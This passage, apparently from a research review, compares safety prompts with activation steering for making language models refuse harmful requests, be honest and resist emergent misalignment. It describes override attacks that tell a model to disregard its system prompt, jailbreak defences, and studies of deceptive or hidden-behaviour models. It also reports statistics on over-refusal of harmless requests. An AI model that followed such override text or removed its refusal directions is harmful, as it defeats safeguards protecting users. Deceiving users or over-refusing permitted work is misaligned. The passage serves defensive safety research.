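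| Kind of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, and mildly encouraging for a safety direction, since caution seems more like a disposition than a set of facts. But the result could also come from their steering a single layer, since imitating public figures may require a different one.

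The near-ties between vectors and prompts on personality and misalignment also look worse for the vectors when coherence is considered. Averaged over all behaviours, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers scored about 88 and 80. This comparison may be too harsh on steering, because the averages include every trial and the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 20, with coherence approaching zero at the highest strengths. At matched coherence, either method could have the higher trait scores.

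The misalignment result also tests control rather than safety, since it comes from making the model behave worse.

### Attacks aimed at the prompt

Wu, Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to a safety setting, in which the model has to avoid a concept that the user asks for. Without an attack, the prompt did better than the vector. In Gemma 3 27B, the prompt scored 1.258 out of 2 and the RePS vector, applied in reverse to suppress the concept, scored 1.031.

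They then wrote requests that told the model to disregard its system prompt, and tested 20 simple rules that a program could check. The order reversed:

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the request | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the request | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The larger model followed instructions better, including the attacker's, which probably explains why the prompt protected it less. The vector's advantage was less consistent in Gemma 2 9B. The vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, where the prompt did slightly better at 0.561.

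A second attack filled the prompt with many examples of the forbidden behaviour. This time, in Gemma 3 12B, the vector did about as well as a prompt placed after the request and much better than one placed before it. But when the prompt comes after the request, the model sometimes reveals the prompt to the user.

Both attacks work through text, and the first explicitly targets the system prompt. A user can't tell a model to disregard a vector in the same way. The test therefore shows that vectors avoid this weakness of prompts, but not that they resist an attacker who designs requests against the steered model.

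### Safety prompts in decoding against steering

Dang and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of safety defences includes two that use prompts, ROSE and Self-CD, and five that steer activations. Both prompt-based defences contrast the probabilities of the next word under two different prompts at every step of the answer, rather than simply putting a safety instruction before the request. ROSE uses a prompt that encourages bad answers and steers the output away from the words that prompt makes likely. Self-CD aims to reduce over-refusal by comparing the probabilities with and without an emphasis on safety.

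Each cell below gives, in order, the percentages for attack success over seven kinds of jailbreak, over-refusal on two sets of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and win rate on AlpacaEval against the undefended model. A win rate of 50 means the defence did not change the quality of ordinary answers.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 6 / 50 | 59 / 5 / 50 | 70 / 14 / 50 |
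| ROSE (prompts) | 20 / 10 / 3 | 55 / 3 / 1 | 49 / 18 / 2 |
| Self-CD (prompts) | 45 / 6 / 2 | 62 / 4 / 1 | 68 / 15 / 2 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23 / 9 / 46 | 30 / 7 / 43 | 58 / 17 / 47 |
| Surgical | 24 / 18 / 47 | 60 / 5 / 49 | 21 / 9 / 39 |
| InferAligner | 28 / 20 / 47 | 34 / 7 / 48 | 29 / 26 / 48 |
| CAST | 37 / 5 / 38 | 58 / 4 / 48 | 66 / 18 / 50 |
| AdaSteer | 8 / 2 / 50 | 8 / 9 / 48 | 14 / 7 / 48 |
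| TERM | 3 / 1 / 51 | 2 / 1 / 52 | 11 / 7 / 49 |

In Llama, ROSE beats both Surgical and InferAligner on the two safety measures. However, with either ROSE or Self-CD, the judge almost never preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of the undefended model, while the steering defences had win rates of 38 to 50%. The models didn't refuse many harmless requests under ROSE or Self-CD, so the low win rates are probably due to badly written answers.

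This is evidence against contrasting two prompts during decoding, but hardly against safety prompts in general, because the table has no row for a plain safety prompt. There is also some doubt about the tuning. The Qwen and Gemma figures for AdaSteer and for no defence match those from AdaSteer's own tests almost exactly. Dang and colleagues either reproduced that setup precisely or reused its results. If they reused the results, AdaSteer's developers had tuned the methods it was compared with.

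The best results in the table come from TERM, which has no safety direction at all. It monitors how spread out the model's attention is while it writes, compared with when it read the prompt, and accumulates the increase into a number $C$ between 0 and 1. It then rescales what one layer adds to the residual stream at the most recent tokens:

$$h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C)$$

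Here $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. When $\omega$ falls below zero, the layer's contribution reverses. Most of the protection depends on this reversal. Without negative values, attacks on Llama succeeded 58% of the time, nearly as often as with no defence. Without the comparison to the prompt, over-refusal rose to 78%.

In a later analysis of Llama, TERM moved the activations for one kind of jailbreak towards a refusal direction and those for harmless XSTest questions away from it, which a fixed vector can't do. A good defence evidently doesn't need a universal direction, though one may still exist. TERM also reduced Qwen's accuracy on school maths from 91.1% to 87.3%, a loss that AlpacaEval doesn't show. Its 1.2% over-refusal rate for Llama on XSTest may slightly understate the problem, because it equals the best value in the researchers' sweeps over layers and window sizes, which used XSTest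 itself.

### Prompt and vector together

*Self-Guard* provides the best evidence on combining the two. It puts one safety reminder in the system prompt and another after the request. The vector is the average prompt shift that these reminders cause at the last token, computed on about 1,000 harmful requests. Adding it while the reminders are still in the prompt gives

$$h'' = h_{\text{prompted}} + \lambda v$$

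so the vector amplifies a change that the prompt has already made. The researchers chose the layers and the strength $\lambda$ on validation data, then tested three Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. The first three columns of results give the percentage of harmful requests answered. FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. F1 on XSTest combines missed refusals and unnecessary ones into a single score, where higher is better, and MATH is accuracy on competition problems.

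| Model | Condition | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest F1 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Neither | 40.8 | 44.3 | 52.0 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| | Prompt | 12.0 | 16.9 | 24.4 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| | Both | 4.8 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| 8B | Neither | 35.5 | 40.3 | 52.2 | 83.1 | 92.2 |
| | Prompt | 10.5 | 10.4 | 19.2 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| | Both | 5.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| 14B | Neither | 38.0 | 33.1 | 47.2 | 87.1 | 92.8 |
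| | Prompt | 6.8 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| | Both | 3.0 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 91.0 | 92.8 |

On HarmBench with the 8B model, attack success fell by 30.5 percentage points, 25 from the prompt and 5.5 from the vector. The vector's share is larger in log-odds, which give more weight to reductions in an already low rate. The prompt added 1.55 to the log-odds of refusal, and the vector added another 0.80. Maths accuracy barely changed.

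Adding the vector also lowered the XSTest score in all three models. The F1 score doesn't show which kind of error increased, but the models probably refused more harmless questions, since attack success fell everywhere else. The researchers' analysis of the models' reasoning supports this. With the prompt alone, the models nearly always noted that a request was risky but sometimes answered it anyway. Adding the vector made words of refusal more likely right after words such as "harmful" or "illegal". This suggests the vector mostly strengthens the tendency to refuse, much as Zheng and colleagues found for safety prompts.

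A better prompt alone might have worked as well as combining the prompt with the vector. ReasoningGuard, a text-only method in the same comparison, left the 8B model answering 3.5% of HarmBench requests and 14.8% of FORTRESS requests, both slightly lower than the combination's rates. On WildJailbreak the two methods' rates were nearly the same. *Self-Guard* also never tests its vector without the prompt, so its results can't be used to calculate the interaction between the two or to tell whether the vector could replace the reminders.

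Outside safety, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) found that adding a matching prompt improved steering of the topic and sentiment of summaries. A weak sentiment vector had more than twice the effect with the prompt as without it. This could be useful because text quality declined at steering strengths above 2, and adding a prompt allows a weaker vector to have the same effect. However, someone who already has a good safety prompt needs to know how much a vector adds to it, which this comparison doesn't show.

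### Who can use which, and what nobody has compared

Often a prompt is the only option, because a vector requires access to the model's activations. Someone who uses a closed model through its developer's interface can only change the text, while the developer, or anyone running a model with public weights, can use both methods. But the vector, its layers and its strength must be tuned again for each model, whereas a prompt can be copied to another model and tried. A prompt's effect may also fade in a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues measured how often Qwen3 8B gave fluent answers containing a requested concept over 20 turns. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their vector. They tested only five concepts, none about safety.

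The most obvious missing experiment is a full four-way comparison using a well-tuned safety prompt, a well-tuned vector, and both kinds of harmless request. *Self-Guard* doesn't test the vector alone, and TERM doesn't test the plain prompt. Zhu and Zhu compared a safety prompt with their Prefix Steering, but didn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Nobody seems to have compared an attention-derived direction with a safety prompt.

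These comparisons also leave out trained prompts. Anyone who can add a vector can also train a prompt's embeddings, as Zheng and colleagues did, so a trained vector should be compared with a trained prompt rather than a quickly handwritten one. The attacks were also mostly fixed in advance. A fair test would give an attacker the same number of attempts against the prompted model, the steered model and a model with both, and let the attacker adapt to each.

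## Testing the direction on different kinds of unsafe behaviour

Most of the tests so far pool all kinds of harm into one attack success rate. A direction can do well on that average and still fail on one kind of harm, and it may have no effect on whether a model lies to its users. Testing whether a direction generalises requires extracting it from one kind of unsafe behaviour and applying it to others.

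### How to set up the test

We can extract a direction $r_i$ from each category of harm $i$, such as fraud, weapons or hate speech, and set its strength so that the model refuses a fixed share of harmless requests, say 5%. We then steer with $r_i$ and record the attack success rate $A_{ij}$ on every category $j$. If the fraud direction lowers attack success on weapons requests from 40% to 12%, and the weapons direction lowers it to 10%, then using the fraud direction for both categories raises attack success on weapons requests by only 2 percentage points. The direction $r_i$ is universal over these categories if $A_{ij}$ is close to $A_{jj}$ for every $j$.

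The test should also include a direction extracted from all the categories together, because separate directions are useful only if they outperform it. Nobody seems to have published the full grid for refusal, though several studies report parts of it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took their 11 categories from four public datasets. Seven concern safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. The other four categories cover requests that a model should decline or question because they treat it as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out essential information or have no definite answer.

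In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions average 0.55, but they vary a great deal. Six of the categories show the range:

| | Crime | Hate speech | Advice | XSTest | Treated as a person | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
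| XSTest | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Treated as a person | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.46 | 1 |

The crime and hate-speech directions are almost the same, while the XSTest and incomplete-request directions are roughly perpendicular. A clustering algorithm separated the seven safety categories from the other four. One of the seven comes from the same dataset as those four, so the algorithm did not simply group categories by dataset.

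Sampling noise explains little of the difference between the categories' directions. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some samples must have overlapped, because the hate-speech category had only about 50 prompts, but overlap can't account for the gap between 0.96 and the cosine of 0.4 between categories. Topic can't fully explain the difference either. When a language model labelled each prompt by subject, every category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

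Joad and colleagues label the XSTest category "over-refusal", but its direction comes from XSTest's unsafe prompts, so it is another safety category. They examined actual over-refusal separately, by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests that the model answered from the average for harmless requests that it refused. This over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. The usual direction may therefore mostly represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, as the separation between harmfulness and refusal would suggest.

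### The same trade-off at different strengths

Steering with almost any of the 11 directions at full strength made the models refuse nearly everything. This makes the directions look more alike than they are, because no refusal rate can exceed 100%. But in Qwen 7B Chat, steering with the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones, almost unchanged from the 50% that the test set was built to give without steering.

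Lower strengths are more informative. For Gemma 2 9B, six of the directions can be compared at settings where over-refusal is similar:

| Direction | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treated as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported ability | 60 | 95% | 69% |
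| No determinate answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The last three directions give almost the same trade-off, but only at twice the strength. This is good evidence that the directions share an effect on refusal, although refusing two-thirds of harmless requests is too many for a deployed model.

At the lowest strength, 10, Gemma refused 89 to 97% of harmful requests and 20 to 29% of harmless ones. That would be a large improvement on the baseline of 50% for both, but the sweep doesn't include a new measurement without steering. In the sweep for Llama 3 8B, the unsteered model refused 44% of harmful requests and 26% of harmless ones, rather than 50% of each, so Gemma's apparent improvement may come partly from an unreliable baseline.

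All 11 directions were also tested on the same mixed set of 200 prompts, so one of them could have worked poorly on a particular kind of harm without this showing in the average.

### Why distinct directions can act alike

If two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, then

$$r_1 = 0.5\,r_2 + 0.87\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $r_2$. A step of one unit along $r_1$ therefore also moves the activation half a unit along $r_2$. If refusal depended only on the position along $r_2$, steering with $r_1$ would have the same effect at twice the strength. The part along $u$ would change something else.

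Gemma's results fit this fairly well. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person has a cosine of 0.41 with the crime direction, so it should need a strength of about $30/0.41 \approx 73$ to match the crime direction at 30. It had done so by 60. The direction for unsupported abilities should need a strength of about 63, and at 60 it already caused slightly more over-refusal than the crime direction did at 30. This is a rough check because Joad and colleagues tried only four strengths.

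Crime need not be special, of course. All the directions could contain a shared direction $s$:

$$r_i = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u_i$$

If the $u_i$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another, the cosine between any two of the $r_i$ is $c^2$. If this cosine is typically 0.5, each $r_i$ would have a cosine of about 0.71 with $s$, and the average of 11 of them would have a cosine of about 0.96 with $s$. Averaging over categories is therefore a better way to look for a universal direction than picking one category, although the average will also contain anything else that the categories share.

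Part of the similarity between these directions comes from the method. Except for XSTest, the categories all use harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activations for crime, hate speech and harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions starting from the harmless average would then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so two directions can have this cosine without sharing a refusal mechanism. A useful control would be to subtract the same harmless average from the average for, say, requests for poems. The resulting direction might also have a sizeable cosine with the others, but steering with it shouldn't make a model refuse.

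### Shared features and different wording

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. For each category, they ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In the middle layer they examined, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories.

That overlap probably overstates the shared structure. An autoencoder usually activates few features at each token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly differ between the two sets. The same features could fill those places every time. The steering results are more convincing. In Gemma, adding the average direction of only the top ten features for a category raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had a much weaker effect.

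Many of the shared features responded to content such as illicit material, disinformation and demands for impossible knowledge. Others were specific to a few categories, such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and they are not very stable. For example, one feature got a label about communications that harm the public in one analysis and a label about unsupported media in another.

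The category-specific parts of the directions seem to affect how a model refuses. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 of Gemma's sampled answers to harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear, and with the direction for professional advice, all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. The wording of a refusal matters in a deployed system because a user who is told that the model doesn't understand a dangerous request has good reason to rephrase it.

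Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Rebuilding the direction from rewritten safety prompts raised the number of Gemma's refusals citing its abilities or identity from 6 to 26 out of 50. Changing other kinds of prompt into safety prompts had much smaller effects, raising the corresponding count from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two of the six rewrites did not measurably increase the intended kind of refusal. The reason for refusing therefore influences the direction separately from the topic, but not consistently.

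Adding a direction can show that it is enough to cause refusal, but not that every refusal depends on it. When the researchers suppressed a direction taken from safety refusals, only some of the refusals of the four other kinds disappeared. A single direction may therefore be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests without being the only mechanism of refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

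Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the single-direction account more directly. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to find directions that met two requirements. Adding the direction had to make a model refuse harmless requests, more strongly at higher strengths, and suppressing it had to reduce refusal without changing answers to harmless requests.

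They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. With $b_1 = (1,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1)$, the cone contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$, because moving backwards along $b_2$ could cancel the effect of $b_1$. The researchers trained the $b_i$ themselves and directions sampled from between them, so that the whole cone would control refusal.

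They found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. Since the $b_i$ are perpendicular, two directions can both control refusal even when the cosine between them is zero. A shared component alone can't explain this.

Later layers can account for some of it. Two perpendicular directions don't interfere at the layer where the intervention happens, but the layers after it are nonlinear and can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed this by intervening on one direction and measuring the cosine between the activations and the other direction. The cosine changed in later layers, and it also changed when they swapped the two directions.

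They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which suppressing either direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that roughly met this condition. Each additional direction had a weaker effect than the previous ones, but a much stronger effect than a random direction, and acting on several together had more effect than acting on one. This is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. However, the mechanisms may be less distinct than they appear, because the researchers trained all the directions on the same target answers, generated with the difference in means.

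If every direction in a cone can produce refusal, one of these infinitely many directions could still be universal, meaning that it works for all kinds of harm. The middle of the cone is a sensible place to start searching because directions near the edges tend to fail first. In a five-dimensional cone, the middle direction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each basis vector $b_i$.

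On XSTest, at any given level of over-refusal, the trained direction made models refuse more harmful requests than the difference-in-means direction did. The poor trade-off with simple steering vectors therefore comes partly from how researchers extract them.

### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked at what changes when a model learns to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreaks and harmless requests, which reduced the average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map $Wx + b$ from each activation before training to the one after it. The matrix $W - I$ describes how the shift depends on the original activation, and singular value decomposition splits it into parts:

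$$W - I = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part moves the activation $x$ by $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)$ along $u_i$. The $\sigma_i$ are in decreasing order, so the first part describes the largest shift. In the first ten layers, one part accounted for nearly all of the change. The number of parts needed then rose, peaking around layer 20.

The dominant direction predicted refusal accurately in the later layers and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Smaller directions responded to how a request was framed. One responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues traced how these directions at layer 14 contributed to the dominant one at layer 25. The direction for harmful subject matter contributed 0.52, the one for ChatGPT 0.09, and the one for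 fictional framing −0.11, so fictional framing made refusal less likely.

Interfering with the smaller directions weakened refusal even when the dominant one was left alone. The smaller directions seem to help determine when the model refuses, and much of their influence passes through the dominant direction. This would explain why one vector can turn on refusal for every kind of harm, even though the model detects it from many cues. It would also explain over-refusal, since adding the dominant direction bypasses those cues.

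Using these directions for steering is complicated because they are the $v_i$, which determine what the shift responds to, rather than the $u_i$, which determine where it goes. The researchers tested removing these directions, but not adding them to make a model safer. Their method also detects only what training changed, and a model that could already recognise toxic content might need no new direction for it.

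### A separate vector for each kind of harm

Someone running a crime-themed game may want its characters to discuss robberies but not produce hate speech. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeSteer for cases like this. For each category of harm, SafeSteer computes a vector by taking a layer's average attention activations for harmless text and subtracting the average for unsafe text from that category. The aim is a safe answer on the same topic rather than a refusal. In one example, a model was asked for insults for a pale person and instead suggested asking whether the person was feeling well.

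They tried two kinds of harmless text, matched questions on the same category and general instructions from Alpaca. Each cell below gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after steering, in the best case they report:

| Model | Category | Matched harmless text | General harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Adult content | 70 → 60 | 70 → 60 |
| | Hate and violence | 80 → 65 | 80 → 0 |
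| | Physical harm | 80 → 55 | 80 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adult content | 87.5 → 0 | 87.5 → 0 |
| | Hate and violence | 92.5 → 0 | 92.5 → 0 |
| | Physical harm | 80 → 0 | 80 → 0 |

The general text worked at least as well as the matched text in every row, so the harmless half of the contrast does not need to be specific to the category. With matched text, the zeros came with a large drop in coherence. Llama 3's coherence score for hate and violence fell from 2.97 to 1.87 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, so some of its answers may have been safe only because they made little sense. With general text, the score fell much less, from 2.95 to 2.73.

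On a second dataset, BeaverTails, steering reduced the share of Llama 3's answers that were unsafe from 61–85% to 1–3%, but again made its answers less coherent. Even with steering, Llama 2 still gave unsafe answers 32–58% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper, *SAFESTEER* (2025), compares the method with two other steering methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that already had extensive safety training. For hate speech, SafeSteer scored 3.46 for helpfulness, compared with 2.77 and 1.96 for the other methods and 3.29 without steering. This is evidence that SafeSteer can preserve useful answers, but it doesn't show that each category needs its own vector. Testing that would require comparing the category vectors with one vector computed from all the categories, and applying each category's vector to the others. The crime and hate-speech directions were close in Gemma, so a pooled vector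 might do nearly as well on those two. Separate vectors would still be useful to the game developer, who wants to restrict one category without restricting another, but only if each vector has little effect outside its own category.

### Failures that refusal can't fix

Refusal helps when the request itself is harmful. When a model gives a harmful answer to a harmless question, steering it towards refusal can only replace one failure with another. A model that hides its own mistake doesn't become more honest by declining to discuss it, and someone in distress needs a kind reply rather than a refusal. Sycophancy and bias also affect answers to ordinary questions. For these behaviours, a safety direction has to change what the model says in its answers.

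Measuring only refusal could miss emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and tested it on eight harmless questions. The share of harmful answers rose sharply, but they found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, which tests how models respond to harmful requests.

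### A direction for emergent misalignment

The most promising result for a shared direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). According to *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), they took a direction from one misaligned version of a Qwen2.5 model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in versions with different fine-tuning. Different kinds of bad training data seem to cause similar internal changes, so a single correction might work for several of them.

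Syed tested four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families after fine-tuning each on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. To find the direction, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's average activation on the same 115 prompts. To correct a model, Syed subtracted this direction at the last layer, on the last token of the prompt.

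Steering with the safety direction reduced the number of replies with unwanted code in all four models. The reduction was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, from 83 to 32 out of 115 replies, and smallest in Gemma 2 2B, from 49 to 28. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in the three models other than Gemma. In Gemma, one random direction produced at least half the reduction that the safety direction did, but three others did not.

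The test counted replies that contained code or references to insecure programming, whether or not they were harmful. A lower count therefore does not necessarily mean less harmful behaviour, since a model could stop inserting code and still give dangerous advice. Fifteen of the 115 prompts were about coding, where some code would be normal. But models also produced such replies to questions about deception and power-seeking, so the count is some evidence of how far the effects of the training had spread.

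Syed subtracted the vector at the last layer, from the last token of the prompt, which also limits what the result shows. No later layers can carry the change to other tokens, so it directly affects only the first token of the answer and can affect the rest only through that token. Perhaps the vector mostly stops answers from opening with code. Adding it to the original models had little effect, raising the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and not at all in the other three, which also suggests that it doesn't control a general tendency to misbehave.

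As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found no difference between its activations and the original model's (effect size 0.0). This would rule out a general effect of fine-tuning if the control model had really changed. It may not have, because almost any training should shift the activations at least a little.

Translating the direction from one model family to another reduced the number of replies with unwanted code by 13 to 46 in six of twelve pairs. But in all six, a random or perpendicular direction had a comparable effect, so the translated vectors may just have disrupted the model. Syed recommends finding a direction within each model instead.

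Internal signs of emergent misalignment may be more useful for detection than ordinary tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. It reports that this feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, whereas misbehaviour appeared in ordinary tests only when the incorrect share was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

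Rao and colleagues give reasons for caution about such signs. They alternately trained a model on good and bad financial advice, and at first it seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the resistance disappeared once the lengths matched. A misalignment direction extracted from data with such a length difference could easily represent answer length too. Sudden changes in the added weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, also did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

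### Steering towards honesty

The single direction that has worked most broadly so far is one for honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asked about it. They ended the model's instructions by telling it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They then averaged the activations over each answer, trained a linear classifier to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

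The classifier also provides a boundary $m$, which they use to steer only the tokens on the dishonest side. Let $\rho$ be a token's position along the honesty direction $r$. One version of the method moves any token with $\rho < m$ to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,r \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Reflection with $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ moves a token at −2 to 4, but moves one at 0.9 only to 1.1. A fixed target of 3 would move both tokens to 3, so the almost neutral token at 0.9 would change by 2.1 instead of 0.2.

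The researchers tested this single direction in Llama 3.3 70B on four kinds of dishonesty. MASK measures whether a model says things it doesn't believe. In the game Among Us, impostors have to deceive the other players, and the researchers steered only the impostors. AuditBench tests whether an AI agent can discover a behaviour that a model was trained to hide. The fourth test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice.

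| Test | Without steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, misaligned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

On AuditBench, the investigator found the hidden behaviour about 80 to 90% of the time with either method, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool. The direction came from the original model but still worked in versions that had learned to hide things or misbehave through fine-tuning.

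The fixed-target method made ordinary answers much worse. In Llama, these answers often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method changed them too. On AlpacaEval, a judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, compared with about 42% for reflection. The Among Us result is therefore harder to interpret, because an impostor that plays badly loses whether or not it is honest. Some of the 95% could reflect incompetence, so the 80% with reflection is better evidence for honesty.

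The honesty direction also only partly corrected the misaligned model, reducing its share of misaligned answers from about 41% to between 21 and 24%. The original model had given none. A model can be honest about bad intentions or sincerely give bad advice, and there is no obvious reason why an honesty direction would prevent either.

Herbster and colleagues extracted a different direction to counter dismissive replies to people in distress. It raised compassion scores to between 71 and 78 out of 100. Honesty and compassion each had their own vector, so steering a model towards both, as well as refusal, may require several vectors at once.

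When combining two steering vectors, the amount of each to add depends on the angle between them. If their cosine is 0.5, moving an activation by one unit along both directions takes two-thirds of a unit of each vector, because each also contributes half its length along the other's direction. If the cosine is −0.5, the vectors partly cancel, and it takes two units of each. Stronger steering usually has more side effects, so the angle between a refusal direction and an honesty direction could matter a great deal. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work, and SteeringSafety's measurements of side effects suggest that such combinations need testing on every behaviour involved.

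## Testing the direction across languages, reasoning and models

Nearly all the directions so far came from English prompts and steered the model they came from. Most of those models answer without writing out any reasoning first. A direction that covers every kind of harm under these conditions could still fail when a user writes in Yoruba, when the model reasons before it answers, or when someone uses the direction in a different model.

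### One vector in fourteen languages

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages. With the English originals, this gave a 14-language dataset called PolyRefuse. They tested models on 572 harmful requests per language, translated the answers back into English, and had a classifier, WildGuard, decide whether the model had refused. Even without steering, the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered varied a great deal between languages:

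| Model | English | German | Arabic | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

They then extracted refusal directions from English, German and Thai prompts and added each one while the models answered in the other languages. Attack success fell to almost zero in most languages, whichever language the direction came from. Removing the English direction weakened refusal in every language, so the languages seem to share a refusal direction.

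In Yoruba, the exception, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered the attack success rate only from 58% to 28%. Ivanova found similarly limited reductions in Qwen2.5 14B for Tajik and for Bashkir, where the rate fell from 88% to 41%. In all three languages the direction prevented about half of the harmful answers, compared with 96% in Belarusian, where the model was safer to begin with.

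The test requests were all harmful, so the tests could not detect over-refusal. The results are good evidence that one direction can cause refusal in many languages, but they don't show whether it makes the models safer to use in any of them.

### What happens to harmless requests

A better test would include harmless requests in every language. According to *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), *BabelSteering* (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026) has this design. It applies refusal vectors from English to eight languages and measures refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal and performance on general tasks.

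The trade-off can differ greatly between languages. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used an English refusal direction $r$ in six other languages and changed the activations by

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot r)\,r$$

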